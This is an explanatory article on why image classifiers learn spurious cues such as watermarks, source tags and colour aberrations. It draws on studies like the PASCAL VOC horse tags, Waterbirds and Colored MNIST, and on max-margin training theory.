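# Why small embedded texts and colour aberrations act as spurious signals in image classification

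## What makes an artefact in a picture a spurious cue?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "horse" or "car", to a picture. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a classifier that recognised many horses by a line of text in the corner of the photograph naming the picture's source.

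The tag is an artefact because it is in the picture but is not part of the object to be classified. Some artefacts are text overlays, such as watermarks, date stamps or the letters on an X-ray. Others are colour aberrations, which are departures from the scene's true colours caused by the lens, the sensor, a laboratory stain or image-processing software. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, mention both among the clues that can lead a classifier to a correct answer for the wrong reason.

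An artefact is a spurious cue when it appears more often with one label than with the others in the training pictures, but that association need not hold in other pictures. A watermark that appears on every photograph in a collection is not a spurious cue, because it cannot help distinguish horses from cars.

### Datasets, classifiers and training

A labelled dataset pairs each picture with the answer a classifier should give. PASCAL VOC 2007, the source of the horse photographs, has 9,963 pictures. The common version of ImageNet, which much of the research in this field relies on, has 1.3 million in 1,000 classes. A computer stores each picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and nothing in the grid marks the pixels of a watermark as less relevant than the pixels of a mane. The label is one entry from a fixed list and doesn't indicate which pixels justify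 it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) makes the same point about bird pictures, where the model gets images and labels but no information about what makes a waterbird a waterbird.

The classifier itself is a function $f_\theta$ that turns a picture $x$ into a score for every label. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its parameters, of which a fairly small modern network has 86 million. Training means finding good values for them, and the ordinary way to do it is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the parameters with the lowest average error on the $n$ training examples:

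$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th picture, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program takes a small batch of pictures, computes whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the loss, changes it slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times.

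The formula contains nothing about horses or where in the picture the evidence lies, so any parameters that lower the average will do. Because it is an average, a rare kind of picture hardly affects it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured the effect of this on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still be right on 98.8% of the training set. The network they trained by ERM fitted all the training pictures, including those 56. On new pictures, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, a figure called the worst-group accuracy. A background is not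 an artefact in the sense used here, but the same arithmetic applies to horses with and without a tag. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) defines groups in this way, one for each pairing of label and spurious attribute.

Developers usually check a classifier by splitting the collection at random before training, fitting the parameters on one part (the training set) and measuring accuracy on the other (the test set). Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the random split makes the two parts alike, because both come from the same source by the same sampling. This check is good for catching a classifier that has merely memorised its examples, but close to useless for detecting reliance on artefacts. If a fifth of the horses in the training set carry a tag, about a fifth of those in the test set do too, so a classifier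 that relies on the tag does well on both. Delzer and Bender (2026) warn in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that accuracy measured this way overstates how well a model will do once the artefact changes or disappears.

### How a network reads a picture

Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results, which gives a map of where each filter's pattern occurs. Pooling layers then condense each small neighbourhood of the map into one value, often the largest, so that filters in later layers cover more of the picture. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues,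 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which first cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a code for its position. Attention layers then mix information between all the tokens, near or far, with weights that depend on the tokens' content. An extra token collects the information that the final layer uses to predict the label.

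A convolutional network thus has locality built in, whereas a vision transformer has to learn most spatial relations from examples. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that transformers use more of the whole picture in their early layers. Kang and colleagues suspect that this makes shortcuts worse, since attention can connect signals from the most distant regions of an image. They may be right, but convolutional networks can also detect these artefacts, because they apply the same filters across the whole image and a coloured fringe a pixel or two wide fits inside a single filter. The classifier with the horse tags used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches, so the problem does not depend on deep networks.

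### Core features, spurious cues and shortcuts

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that are likely to occur with it but are not part of it, such as "fingers" for the class "band aid". Telling the two apart takes human judgement. Singla and Feizi showed crowd workers what 1,160 units inside a trained network responded to, five for each of 232 ImageNet classes. For 160 of these units, the majority answered that it was a separate object or the background.

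A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that rests on a spurious cue. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these pictures correctly: going by shape, counting the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or going by location. People use shape, but a simple network with three fully connected layers used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between shape and position. Nothing in the training pictures indicated which rule was intended. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut because of how it is built. Architecture therefore affects which cues a model can use, though it does not remove the ambiguity in the data.

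The statistical condition is short. Let $Y$ be the label and let $A$ record whether the artefact is present. The two are associated in the training data when

$$P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid A) \neq P_{\text{train}}(Y)$$

and the association is spurious when it does not hold where the model is used. Take an invented collection of 1,000 photographs with 100 horses, in which 20 of the horses and 2 of the other pictures carry a tag. The chance that a random picture shows a horse is 10%. Among tagged pictures it is 20 out of 22, or 91%. Now move to a collection with the same share of horses where tags fall on pictures regardless of content, and the chance for a tagged picture drops back to 10%.

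Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put core features into the same picture. They treat an image $x$ as made up of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$, and split the probability of the label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The left factor is the evidence from the object, and the right factor is the overall frequency of the label. The middle factor is the artefact's contribution, which equals 1 for a watermark spread evenly over all classes. In the invented collection, a tag multiplies the probability of "horse" by about nine if core features are ignored.

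When core features such as the animal itself are also considered, the factor by which a tag can raise the probability of a class is limited, because no probability can exceed 1. If the visible animal already makes "horse" 95% likely, a tag can multiply that probability by at most about 1.05. If the animal is small, dark or half hidden and the probability is 20%, the factor can be as high as 5. An ideal predictor would gain little from the tag on a clear photograph. Real classifiers can gain more because they extract core features imperfectly, and barely at all early in training.

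Researchers use "spurious" in different senses. In statistics the word describes a correlation without causation, due to chance or to a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 65 papers in a first round of reading and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Authors called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because a person would not use it, or because it could do harm. A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not in another. For example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one might keep predicting the other fairly well on new data even though neither causes the other.

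The formal definition in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires the attribute to occur with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a perfect correlation can also be spurious, for example if every waterbird picture in a dataset carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. That objection seems right, and the condition above accommodates it, since it compares training with use and sets no limit on the strength of the correlation. *Mind the GAP* (2024) makes the same comparison and gives the text font on chest X-rays as an example. A drawback of this comparison is that the same tag would be a spurious cue for a classifier of holiday snapshots but a dependable one for a classifier that only ever receives pictures from the same website. For most artefacts, though, the causal test agrees with the practical one,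 because adding a tag to a picture does not change the object it shows.

### The association and its use

An association in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it, so counting tags in a dataset shows only that a shortcut is available. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same horse photographs, and only the one built on Fisher vectors depended on the tag. The other, a deep network, gave nearly the same output after they cut the tag away.

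People often call such reliance the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Germany in the early 1900s. Its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst put large blinders on Hans and asked again. He reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse was right in 89% of 56 tests when it could see the questioner and in 6% of 35 when it could not. The cue was a slight, involuntary upward jerk of the questioner's head when the taps reached the correct number.

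An earlier round with smaller blinders had nearly led to the opposite conclusion. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could be sure whether Hans had peeked, and he was right in 72% of those. Anyone who counted them as blind tests, as von Osten did, would have decided that the horse needed no visual signs. A test set has the same fault if its horse pictures still carry the tags, because a high score on it doesn't show that the classifier can do without them.

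### The kinds of artefact

Delzer and Bender list both watermarks and colour casts among the low-level signals that networks often rely on. The two get into pictures in quite different ways.

| Artefact | How it arises | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark or copyright notice | A photographer or agency prints a name or logo over the picture to mark ownership | A corner, or faintly across the frame |
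| Source tag | A website or photographer adds a line saying where the picture comes from | Usually a corner or the lower edge |
| Date stamp | The camera writes the date into the picture | A corner |
| X-ray marker | A technician places a metal letter or token beside the patient, or software prints text on the image | Near the edge |
| Writing in the scene | The camera records a sign, a price label or a package | Anywhere |
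| Chromatic aberration | The lens brings different colours to slightly different places | Coloured fringes along sharp edges |
| Colour cast | The camera misjudges the colour of the light, or its sensor responds differently from another model's | The whole picture |
| Staining difference | Laboratories dye tissue by different recipes and scan it on different machines | The whole slide |
| Demosaicing trace | Each sensor pixel records one colour, and software estimates the other two from its neighbours | Fine detail |
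| Compression trace | Software discards fine detail block by block, and often stores colour at lower resolution than brightness (chroma subsampling) | The whole picture, most visibly at coloured edges |

A tag occupies its own region of a picture, so an investigator can crop it out or paste it onto another picture. A colour cast covers the horse as well as the grass, so drawing a box around the horse does not separate it from the cast. Singla and Feizi concede that their method, which highlights regions, might miss cues that have no location.

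## How do text and colour artefacts come to line up with labels?

If photographs of horses have a line of text in the corner more often than photographs of cars, the reason is how people took, processed, collected or labelled the pictures, not anything about horses themselves. This can happen in at least six ways. In the diagrams below, an arrow means that one thing helps cause another.

### Six causal routes

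The horse tags in PASCAL VOC probably came from a few photographers who specialised in horse shows, supplied a good share of the horse pictures and stamped what they uploaded. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that an automatic crawl of Flickr, a photo-sharing site, supplied the dataset's pictures, and that the horse pictures in particular very often carried a copyright watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues found tags on about 20% of the horse pictures and note that many of the others came from horse shows.

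> horse in the picture ← horse-show photographer → tag in the corner

The horse and the tag both depend on who took the photograph, and neither affects the other. If the same photographer started covering dog shows, the tag would appear on pictures of dogs. Neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC competition nor its entrants noticed the tags for almost a decade. The tags were easy to miss because hardly anyone looks through thousands of pictures one by one, and people who do are paying attention to the horses.

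The subject of a photo can also determine the equipment, settings or framing. Photographing a bat at night requires a flash or a high ISO setting, and photographing a beetle requires a close-up lens. These choices affect the photo's colours and fine detail.

> subject → equipment, settings or framing → trace in the pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a case of this in their own deep network, the one that ignored the horse tags. It accepted only square pictures, so they shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels at the border. On aeroplane pictures the strips were mostly plain blue, because the sky reached the edge of the frame. The network learned to use these strips as evidence for "aeroplane", and its output changed a good deal when the researchers padded the pictures differently. *A survey of Identification and mitigation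 of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) lists sensor quality, pre-processing and compression among the sources of such differences between images, and describes a set of pseudo-colour satellite images that automatic pre-processing had biased. Such an association can also hold in new collections, as long as people keep photographing and processing the subject in the same way.

Sellers put text on pictures of their goods. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) lists asserting ownership, deterring unauthorised use and signalling authenticity as purposes of a watermark. A company advertising its goods has all of these motives and also wants buyers to get in touch.

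> object on sale → advertising photograph → seller's name across it

The best-known instance is the ImageNet class "carton", where Chinese watermarks name carton factories or their contacts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, conjecture that this link already existed on the web. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, found that networks trained on ImageNet also associate Chinese characters with "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". All four are manufactured goods, which fits the trade explanation, though a network's response is only indirect evidence about its training pictures. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) adds that carton pictures often have a domain name or timestamp in the bottom-right corner, but that the common practice of cropping pictures to their centre removes this text before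 training.

Diagnosis can add marks that show up in images. A doctor who suspects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, may outline the spot in ink for a surgeon to remove, and a photograph taken after that but before the surgery shows the ink as well as the spot.

> melanoma → suspicious look → doctor's ink outline

*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept pictures with surgical markings in its data. It argues that the ink probably mattered less there, since every lesion needed removal and none was benign, but acknowledges that doctors might still outline the more suspicious ones. When a dataset includes benign moles, the effect can be large enough to matter. Julia Winkler and colleagues found that ink raised a network's melanoma scores and its false alarms, as reported in Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training*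 (2019). The ink records a judgement the classifier is supposed to make, and it will be missing when somebody photographs a spot that no doctor has seen yet.

Chance can produce an association in a small class, which Ye and colleagues call sampling noise.

> small sample → uneven spread of tags → apparent link between tag and label

Suppose 1% of all pictures carry a tag regardless of content, and a dataset has 1,000 classes of 20 pictures each. By chance, about 17 of the classes (1.7%) would have two or more tagged pictures. The tag would be at least ten times as common in those classes as it is overall, so it would seem to go with their labels. With 1,000 pictures per class, a tenfold excess would almost never occur.

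It is hard to name a real dataset where chance alone made tags line up with a label, because somebody added each tag for a reason. Chance may have played a part in PASCAL VOC. Lapuschkin and colleagues list the dataset's small size and lack of diversity among the reasons their Fisher vector classifier relied so much on context. Tagged pictures also tend to come in batches from the same photographer, so the role of chance depends on the number of photographers, which can be tiny even in a class with hundreds of pictures. If the crawler had missed a handful of accounts, the horse pictures might have had hardly any tags.

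Finally, people sometimes mark pictures on purpose. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021) proposes doing this to spoil a dataset for anyone who trains on it.

> label → matching number → mark on the picture

The method numbers the classes and stamps each picture with its class number in handwritten digits. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, "airplane" is class 0, so every aeroplane gets a randomly chosen handwritten zero. ImageNet's 1,000 classes need up to three digits. If $M$ is a mask that equals 1 on the strokes of the digits and 0 elsewhere, the marked picture is

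$$x' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)\,M x + (1-M)\,x$$

The digit changes the picture $x$ only along its strokes, where $\alpha$ sets the digit's opacity from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the digit covers the picture). A network can then score well on the marked pictures by recognising the digits, without learning what an aeroplane looks like.

### Nearly conclusive, yet rare

The strength of a cue depends on how many pictures in the class carry the artefact and how many pictures outside it do. Take an invented dataset of 10,000 pictures. Of the 1,000 horses, 200 carry a tag, and of the 9,000 other pictures, 9 do. Then

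$$P(\text{horse} \mid \text{tag}) = \frac{200}{200+9} \approx 96\%, \qquad P(\text{horse} \mid \text{no tag}) = \frac{800}{800+8991} \approx 8\%$$

against a base rate of 10%. A tag is 200 times as common among horses (20%) as among the other pictures (0.1%), so finding one multiplies the odds of "horse" by 200. Finding none multiplies them by only 0.8, because most pictures of either kind have no tag.

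A cue can thus be nearly conclusive where it is present and still cover only a fifth of the class. A classifier that relied on the tag alone would miss 800 of the 1,000 horses. Its overall accuracy would be 91.9%, hardly better than the 90% it could get by never answering "horse". Training can lower the loss much further if the classifier also learns what horses and their surroundings look like, so it will probably learn a mixture of cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a mixture when they grouped the Fisher vector classifier's decisions by the image regions that most influenced them. The classifier recognised some horses by horse and rider, some by the hurdles, and others by the tag.

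Skin pictures provide a real example on a larger scale. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 21,804 of them from a public archive. Coloured patches, which serve as colour calibration charts, appear in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign pictures and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. Every picture with a chart in this collection is therefore benign, and the share of malignant pictures rises from 11.5% overall to 19.5% among those without a chart. Such a clean division suggests that the charts came from contributors who sent in only benign cases, which would make this another common source.

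### Random splits and larger datasets

A random split gives the test set about the same proportions. If a developer sets aside 2,000 of the 10,000 invented pictures, the test set will include about 40 tagged horses and about two tagged pictures of something else. A classifier that calls every tagged picture a horse will make about two mistakes because of the tag, or 0.1% of the test set, and it may get dozens of difficult horses right.

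A random split of the skin pictures can't reveal the most serious error. Nauta and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the collection to training and 20% to testing. No malignant picture in the collection has a chart, so the test set can't show how the classifier handles a cancer photographed beside one. To find out, the researchers had to paste charts into malignant pictures.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured how misleading it can be to test networks on pictures with the same spurious pattern as their training data. They took 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs and put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second version, they put the watermark on half of all pictures regardless of the animal. They trained networks on random splits of each version and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random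 dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture (0.5 is chance). On test pictures with the 80/20 pattern, networks trained on that pattern scored 0.92 and those trained on the balanced version scored 0.89. On balanced test pictures, the networks trained on the 80/20 pattern fell to 0.79 and the others stayed at 0.89. Testing only on 80/20 pictures would therefore have led to choosing the networks that did worse when the watermark was unrelated to the animal.

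*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) compared a Fisher vector classifier with a deep network by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks true examples above the rest. The deep network led by about 25 percentage points for "sheep", but for "horse" it scored 81.6% against the Fisher vector classifier's 80.5%, although only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. The similar horse scores could easily have been mistaken for evidence that both had learned to recognise horses equally well.

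The accuracy gap can be even larger when several cues line up with the label. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) rebuilt the Waterbirds dataset with a stock-photo watermark as well as the usual backgrounds, and tied both closely to the type of bird. Ordinary training reached 98.9% accuracy on test pictures from the same distribution, but 66.5% on the worst group. The watermark explains only part of that difference, because the network relied more heavily on the background.

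Sometimes an official test set differs from the training set by accident. Li and colleagues found no watermarks on the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified only 48% of those pictures correctly, compared with 76% across all classes. A low score is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause, because some classes are harder than others.

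Collecting more data from the same source doesn't fix the problem. With ten times as many pictures, the invented dataset would have 2,000 tagged horses and 90 other tagged pictures, so 96% of tagged pictures would still be horses. The association would only become easier to estimate. Associations that arise by chance, however, shrink as the sample grows.

Even a new source may not help much. If the developer adds 40,000 untagged pictures, a tenth of them of horses, the tags cover 4% of the horses instead of 20%, but 200 of the 209 tagged pictures still show horses. Adding tagged pictures of other things would weaken the cue, and 191 of them would reduce the share of tagged pictures that show horses to 50%. Ordinary web collection may fail to supply these if the link exists across the web. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection with versions of 400 million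 and 2 billion pictures.

### How surveys classify the origins

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* divides spurious correlations by where they arise. World-induced correlations already exist in what the survey calls the ground-truth distribution. Waterbirds, for example, do spend more time near water. Sampling-induced correlations arise because a dataset gives a distorted view of that distribution. The survey further separates accidental correlations, such as those caused by careless web scraping, from intentional ones. Some intentional correlations are hostile, as when an attacker plants a small coloured patch in some training pictures so that the patch later triggers a chosen label. Others are benign, as in datasets that researchers build to study shortcuts.

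Chance and deliberate marking fit this scheme easily, and so does the common source, since a wider sample of horse photographs would have included fewer tags. The carton watermarks are harder to place. If the ground truth means all cartons, the watermarks are a sampling error, because cartons in a warehouse don't have watermarks over them. If it means all photographs of cartons on the web, the correlation exists in the world, as Li and colleagues describe it. The survey's division therefore depends on which population is meant, and so does the remedy. Better sampling can remove a correlation that sampling introduced, but a perfectly fair sample of web photographs would still contain the watermarks.

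Ye and colleagues say that spurious correlations often stem from selection bias, commonly in the form of limited data, unbalanced groups or sampling noise. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces only sampling-induced correlations to selection bias. This narrower account fits the aeroplanes better, because even a random sample of aeroplane photographs would have sky at the edges, which the padding would turn into blue strips.

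The surveys and experiments also use the term "confounder" differently. In the study of causes, a confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. By that definition, the horse-show photographer is a confounder but the tag is not. Many machine-learning papers call the tag a confounder, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends against this usage. Clark and colleagues write that the horse watermark acted as a confounder, and in the next paragraph give the causal definition, which the watermark does not meet. Their cat and dog pictures have no confounder in the strict sense, because the experimenters chose how often to stamp pictures based on their labels. The survey also points out that a model that predicts a cause from its effect can go wrong without any third variable.

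"Shortcut" also has two meanings. Li and colleagues define shortcuts as unintended decision rules, but they also use the word for the cues in a training set. Ye and colleagues use it for spurious correlations that a model has learned. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because erasing a watermark from the training pictures does not remove a rule that a network has already learned.

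## Why does a classifier learn the artefact when the object is in view?

A network can learn to use a tag in the corner of an image even when a horse fills the frame. Training usually gives some weight to both, which does harm when the artefact's weight is large enough to outweigh the object. This can happen because the object is the less reliable cue in the training data, in which case ordinary training should favour the artefact. It can also happen when the object is a perfect cue, which is harder to explain.

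### Cues vote with their log-odds

Suppose there are two equally common labels, +1 and −1, and several cues. Cue $i$ points to one of the labels ($z_i = +1$ or $-1$) and is right with probability $p_i$. Suppose also that, once the label is known, one cue's being right says nothing about whether another is. Bayes' rule then multiplies the evidence from the cues, so the logarithms add:

$$\log \frac{P(Y=+1 \mid z)}{P(Y=-1 \mid z)} = \sum_i z_i \,\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

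The term $\log(p/(1-p))$ is the log-odds of the cue. A cue that is right half the time gets a vote of 0, one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, and one that is right 99% of the time gets 4.60. Logistic regression, which is ERM with the cross-entropy loss for a classifier that adds up weighted cues, learns these votes given enough data. *Peel, Don't Whack* proves this and shows that the size of a cue cancels out. If the tag appeared at twice the contrast, logistic regression would halve its weight and the vote would stay the same.

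The standard demonstration is Colored MNIST, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Then they coloured each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, or 85% on average. The votes are

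$$\text{shape: } \log\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.10, \qquad \text{colour: } \log\frac{0.85}{0.15} = 1.73$$

When shape and colour disagree, the evidence from colour is stronger by 0.63 in log-odds, and colour is right in about 65% of those cases. The most accurate rule for this training data therefore always follows the colour and is right 85% of the time. The shape affects only how confident the prediction should be.

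Small networks trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets, and the excess over 85% can only come from memorising individual pictures. In the test set, the colour agreed with the label just 10% of the time, and accuracy dropped to 17.1%. The same kind of network trained on greyscale pictures scored 73.0% there, close to the ceiling of 75%, so it could learn the shapes. The networks trained on coloured pictures failed because following the colour gave higher accuracy on their training pictures than following the shape.

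Because votes add, several weak artefacts can together outweigh an object that would outweigh each of them alone. Three artefacts that are each right 70% of the time have a combined vote of 2.54, against 2.20 for an object that is right 90% of the time. In simulations with 100,000 examples, *Peel, Don't Whack* found that adding the votes gave a different result from the fitted classifier in only 0.39% of 7,680 checks. A deep network trained on pictures with four added artefacts came close to the same pattern.

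Objects in photographs are much better cues than the digits in Colored MNIST, because people assign the labels by looking at the object. A perfect horse detector would therefore be right nearly always. If it were right 99.9% of the time, it would add 6.9 to the log-odds that a picture is labelled "horse", while a tag 200 times as common among horse pictures as among others would add 5.3. But networks extract core features poorly early in training, and a half-trained horse detector that is right 95% of the time would add only 2.9, less than the tag. This explains why networks rely on artefacts early in training, but not why the reliance persists in networks that eventually classify every training picture correctly.

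### A perfect object can lose to a larger artefact

Suppose the object is a perfect cue, with a value $x_1$ of +1 for one label and −1 for the other. The artefact also agrees with the label in every training picture, but its value $x_2$ is +1.5 or −1.5. The size of each value represents how strongly the cue moves the numbers that the classifier adds up. The classifier computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and the sign of the sum determines the label.

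Start with both weights at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its cue, so every step on every picture moves the weights in the direction (1, 1.5). They stay in that ratio however long training lasts. On a training picture, the two cues contribute $1 \times 1 + 1.5 \times 1.5 = 3.25$ in favour of the right label. On a new picture where the artefact points the wrong way, the sum is

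$$1 - 2.25 = -1.25$$

and the classifier gets it wrong, with the object in full view. The size of a cue counts twice, once when training sets the weight and again when the classifier applies it.

Training from other starting points would also end up at this ratio. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the scores after every picture is classified correctly, and the pictures with the lowest scores dominate the remaining loss. When some weighted sum of the cues can separate the classes, gradient descent therefore tends towards the max-margin solution, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training picture. That distance is 1 using the object alone, 1.5 using the artefact alone, and 1.80 using both. *Peel, Don't Whack* gives the general form, in which each cue in this regime contributes to the score in proportion to the square of its size.

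The derivation no longer holds if even one training picture has an artefact that points to the wrong label. The weights must then satisfy both $w_1 + 1.5w_2 \geq 1$ and $w_1 - 1.5w_2 \geq 1$, and the smallest weights that do so are (1, 0), which ignore the artefact completely. If there is instead one mislabelled picture, in which the artefact agrees with the label and the object does not, the smallest solution is (0, 0.67), which ignores the object. In a simulation for *Peel, Don't Whack*, one such mislabelled picture among 1,000 reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero after 873 training steps.

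### Why counterexamples in the data do not prevent it

Real datasets often contain counterexamples to the cue. About 80% of the horses in PASCAL VOC had no tag, and Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land. By the argument just given, either set should have been enough to stop a classifier from relying on the cue. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two ways in which a classifier can still come to rely on it, called statistical skew and geometric skew.

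Statistical skew arises because training stops before the classifier reaches the max-margin solution, which ignores the artefact. Suppose the artefact from the example above agrees with the label in 90% of the training pictures. At the first step all pictures influence the weights equally, and the average update is proportional to $(1,\ 0.8 \times 1.5) = (1,\ 1.2)$. A picture whose artefact conflicts with its label then gets a score proportional to $1 - 1.8$, which has the wrong sign. Later steps correct this, because the conflicting pictures have the largest losses and so influence the weights most, but the updates shrink as the losses do. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the artefact's share of the output falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, and that it falls more slowly the stronger the correlation was. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a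 million only halves the artefact's share.

One experiment isolated this effect by using two copies of every picture, one with a spurious cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change where the max-margin boundary lies, so any added reliance on the cue must come from the dynamics of training. Networks trained on the unbalanced set did worse than those trained on the balanced set when the cue changed at test time. This held for handwritten digits with an extra channel switched on or off, and for CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line drawn on them.

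Geometric skew affects even a classifier trained forever. Some horses are dark, distant or half hidden, and classifying them by the object alone takes large weights that magnify faint evidence. The more pictures there are, the more such hard cases turn up. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed that the required weights grow with the number of pictures, though they only guess that hard cases are the reason. The few pictures in which the artefact disagrees with the label contain few hard cases, so small weights suffice for them. It is therefore cheaper to let the artefact handle the majority and use the object mainly for the minority. If $r$ is the ratio of the weights needed for the minority to those needed for everything (measured by their overall length), and the artefact has size 1, the artefact's weight in the max-margin solution obeys

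$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\leq\; w_{\text{artefact}} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

When $r = 0.01$, the artefact's weight is at least 0.8. Flipping the artefact in a picture with exactly the required margin of 1 then reduces that margin by at least 1.6, so the picture is misclassified. When $r$ is close to 1, the upper bound keeps the weight close to zero.

In a further experiment on colour aberrations, researchers tinted most pictures of cats and dogs bluish and a minority greenish, with no correlation between the tint and the animal. When all the test pictures were greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20%. The researchers attribute the drop to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. Counting the tints in each class would not have revealed this correlation.

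*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains the same puzzle by memorisation. The training set has 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number is a perfect cue of size 1, one is a shortcut of size 10 that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 298 are noise. After 50,000 passes over the data, a linear classifier had a training accuracy of 100% and a loss of about a billionth. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than guessing. It got about 90% of the test examples right when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it did not.

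The classifier had used the shortcut for most of the training data and memorised the hundred or so counterexamples by their noise. This is easy when there are many noise dimensions, because the boost to each memorised example grows with the number of dimensions, while the disturbance to all the others grows only with its square root. The Waterbirds network, which fitted every waterbird on land in training, may have done the same, since each photograph has tens of thousands of pixels by which it can be memorised.

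*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says that overparameterised models, which have more parameters than training examples, are especially prone to this. Overparameterisation may contribute, but it isn't necessary, because Puli and colleagues saw the same effect in a model with 300 parameters and 1,000 training examples. They attribute it to the max-margin tendency itself. In the same linear setting, they prove that a classifier that gives all training examples the same margin must use only the perfect cue. Loss functions designed to even out the margins also reduced shortcut learning in their vision and language tests.

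The weak point of this account is the factor of 10. Puli and colleagues chose it to reproduce the common finding that networks learn shortcuts first, so the theory assumes the artefact has an advantage. Whether a tag or a tint has such an advantage over a horse depends on the network.

### Simple cues crowd out complex ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) offers one answer. It measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A cue with all positive examples on one side and all negative examples on the other needs one piece. If the labels alternate in seven bands along a line, the boundary needs six pieces.

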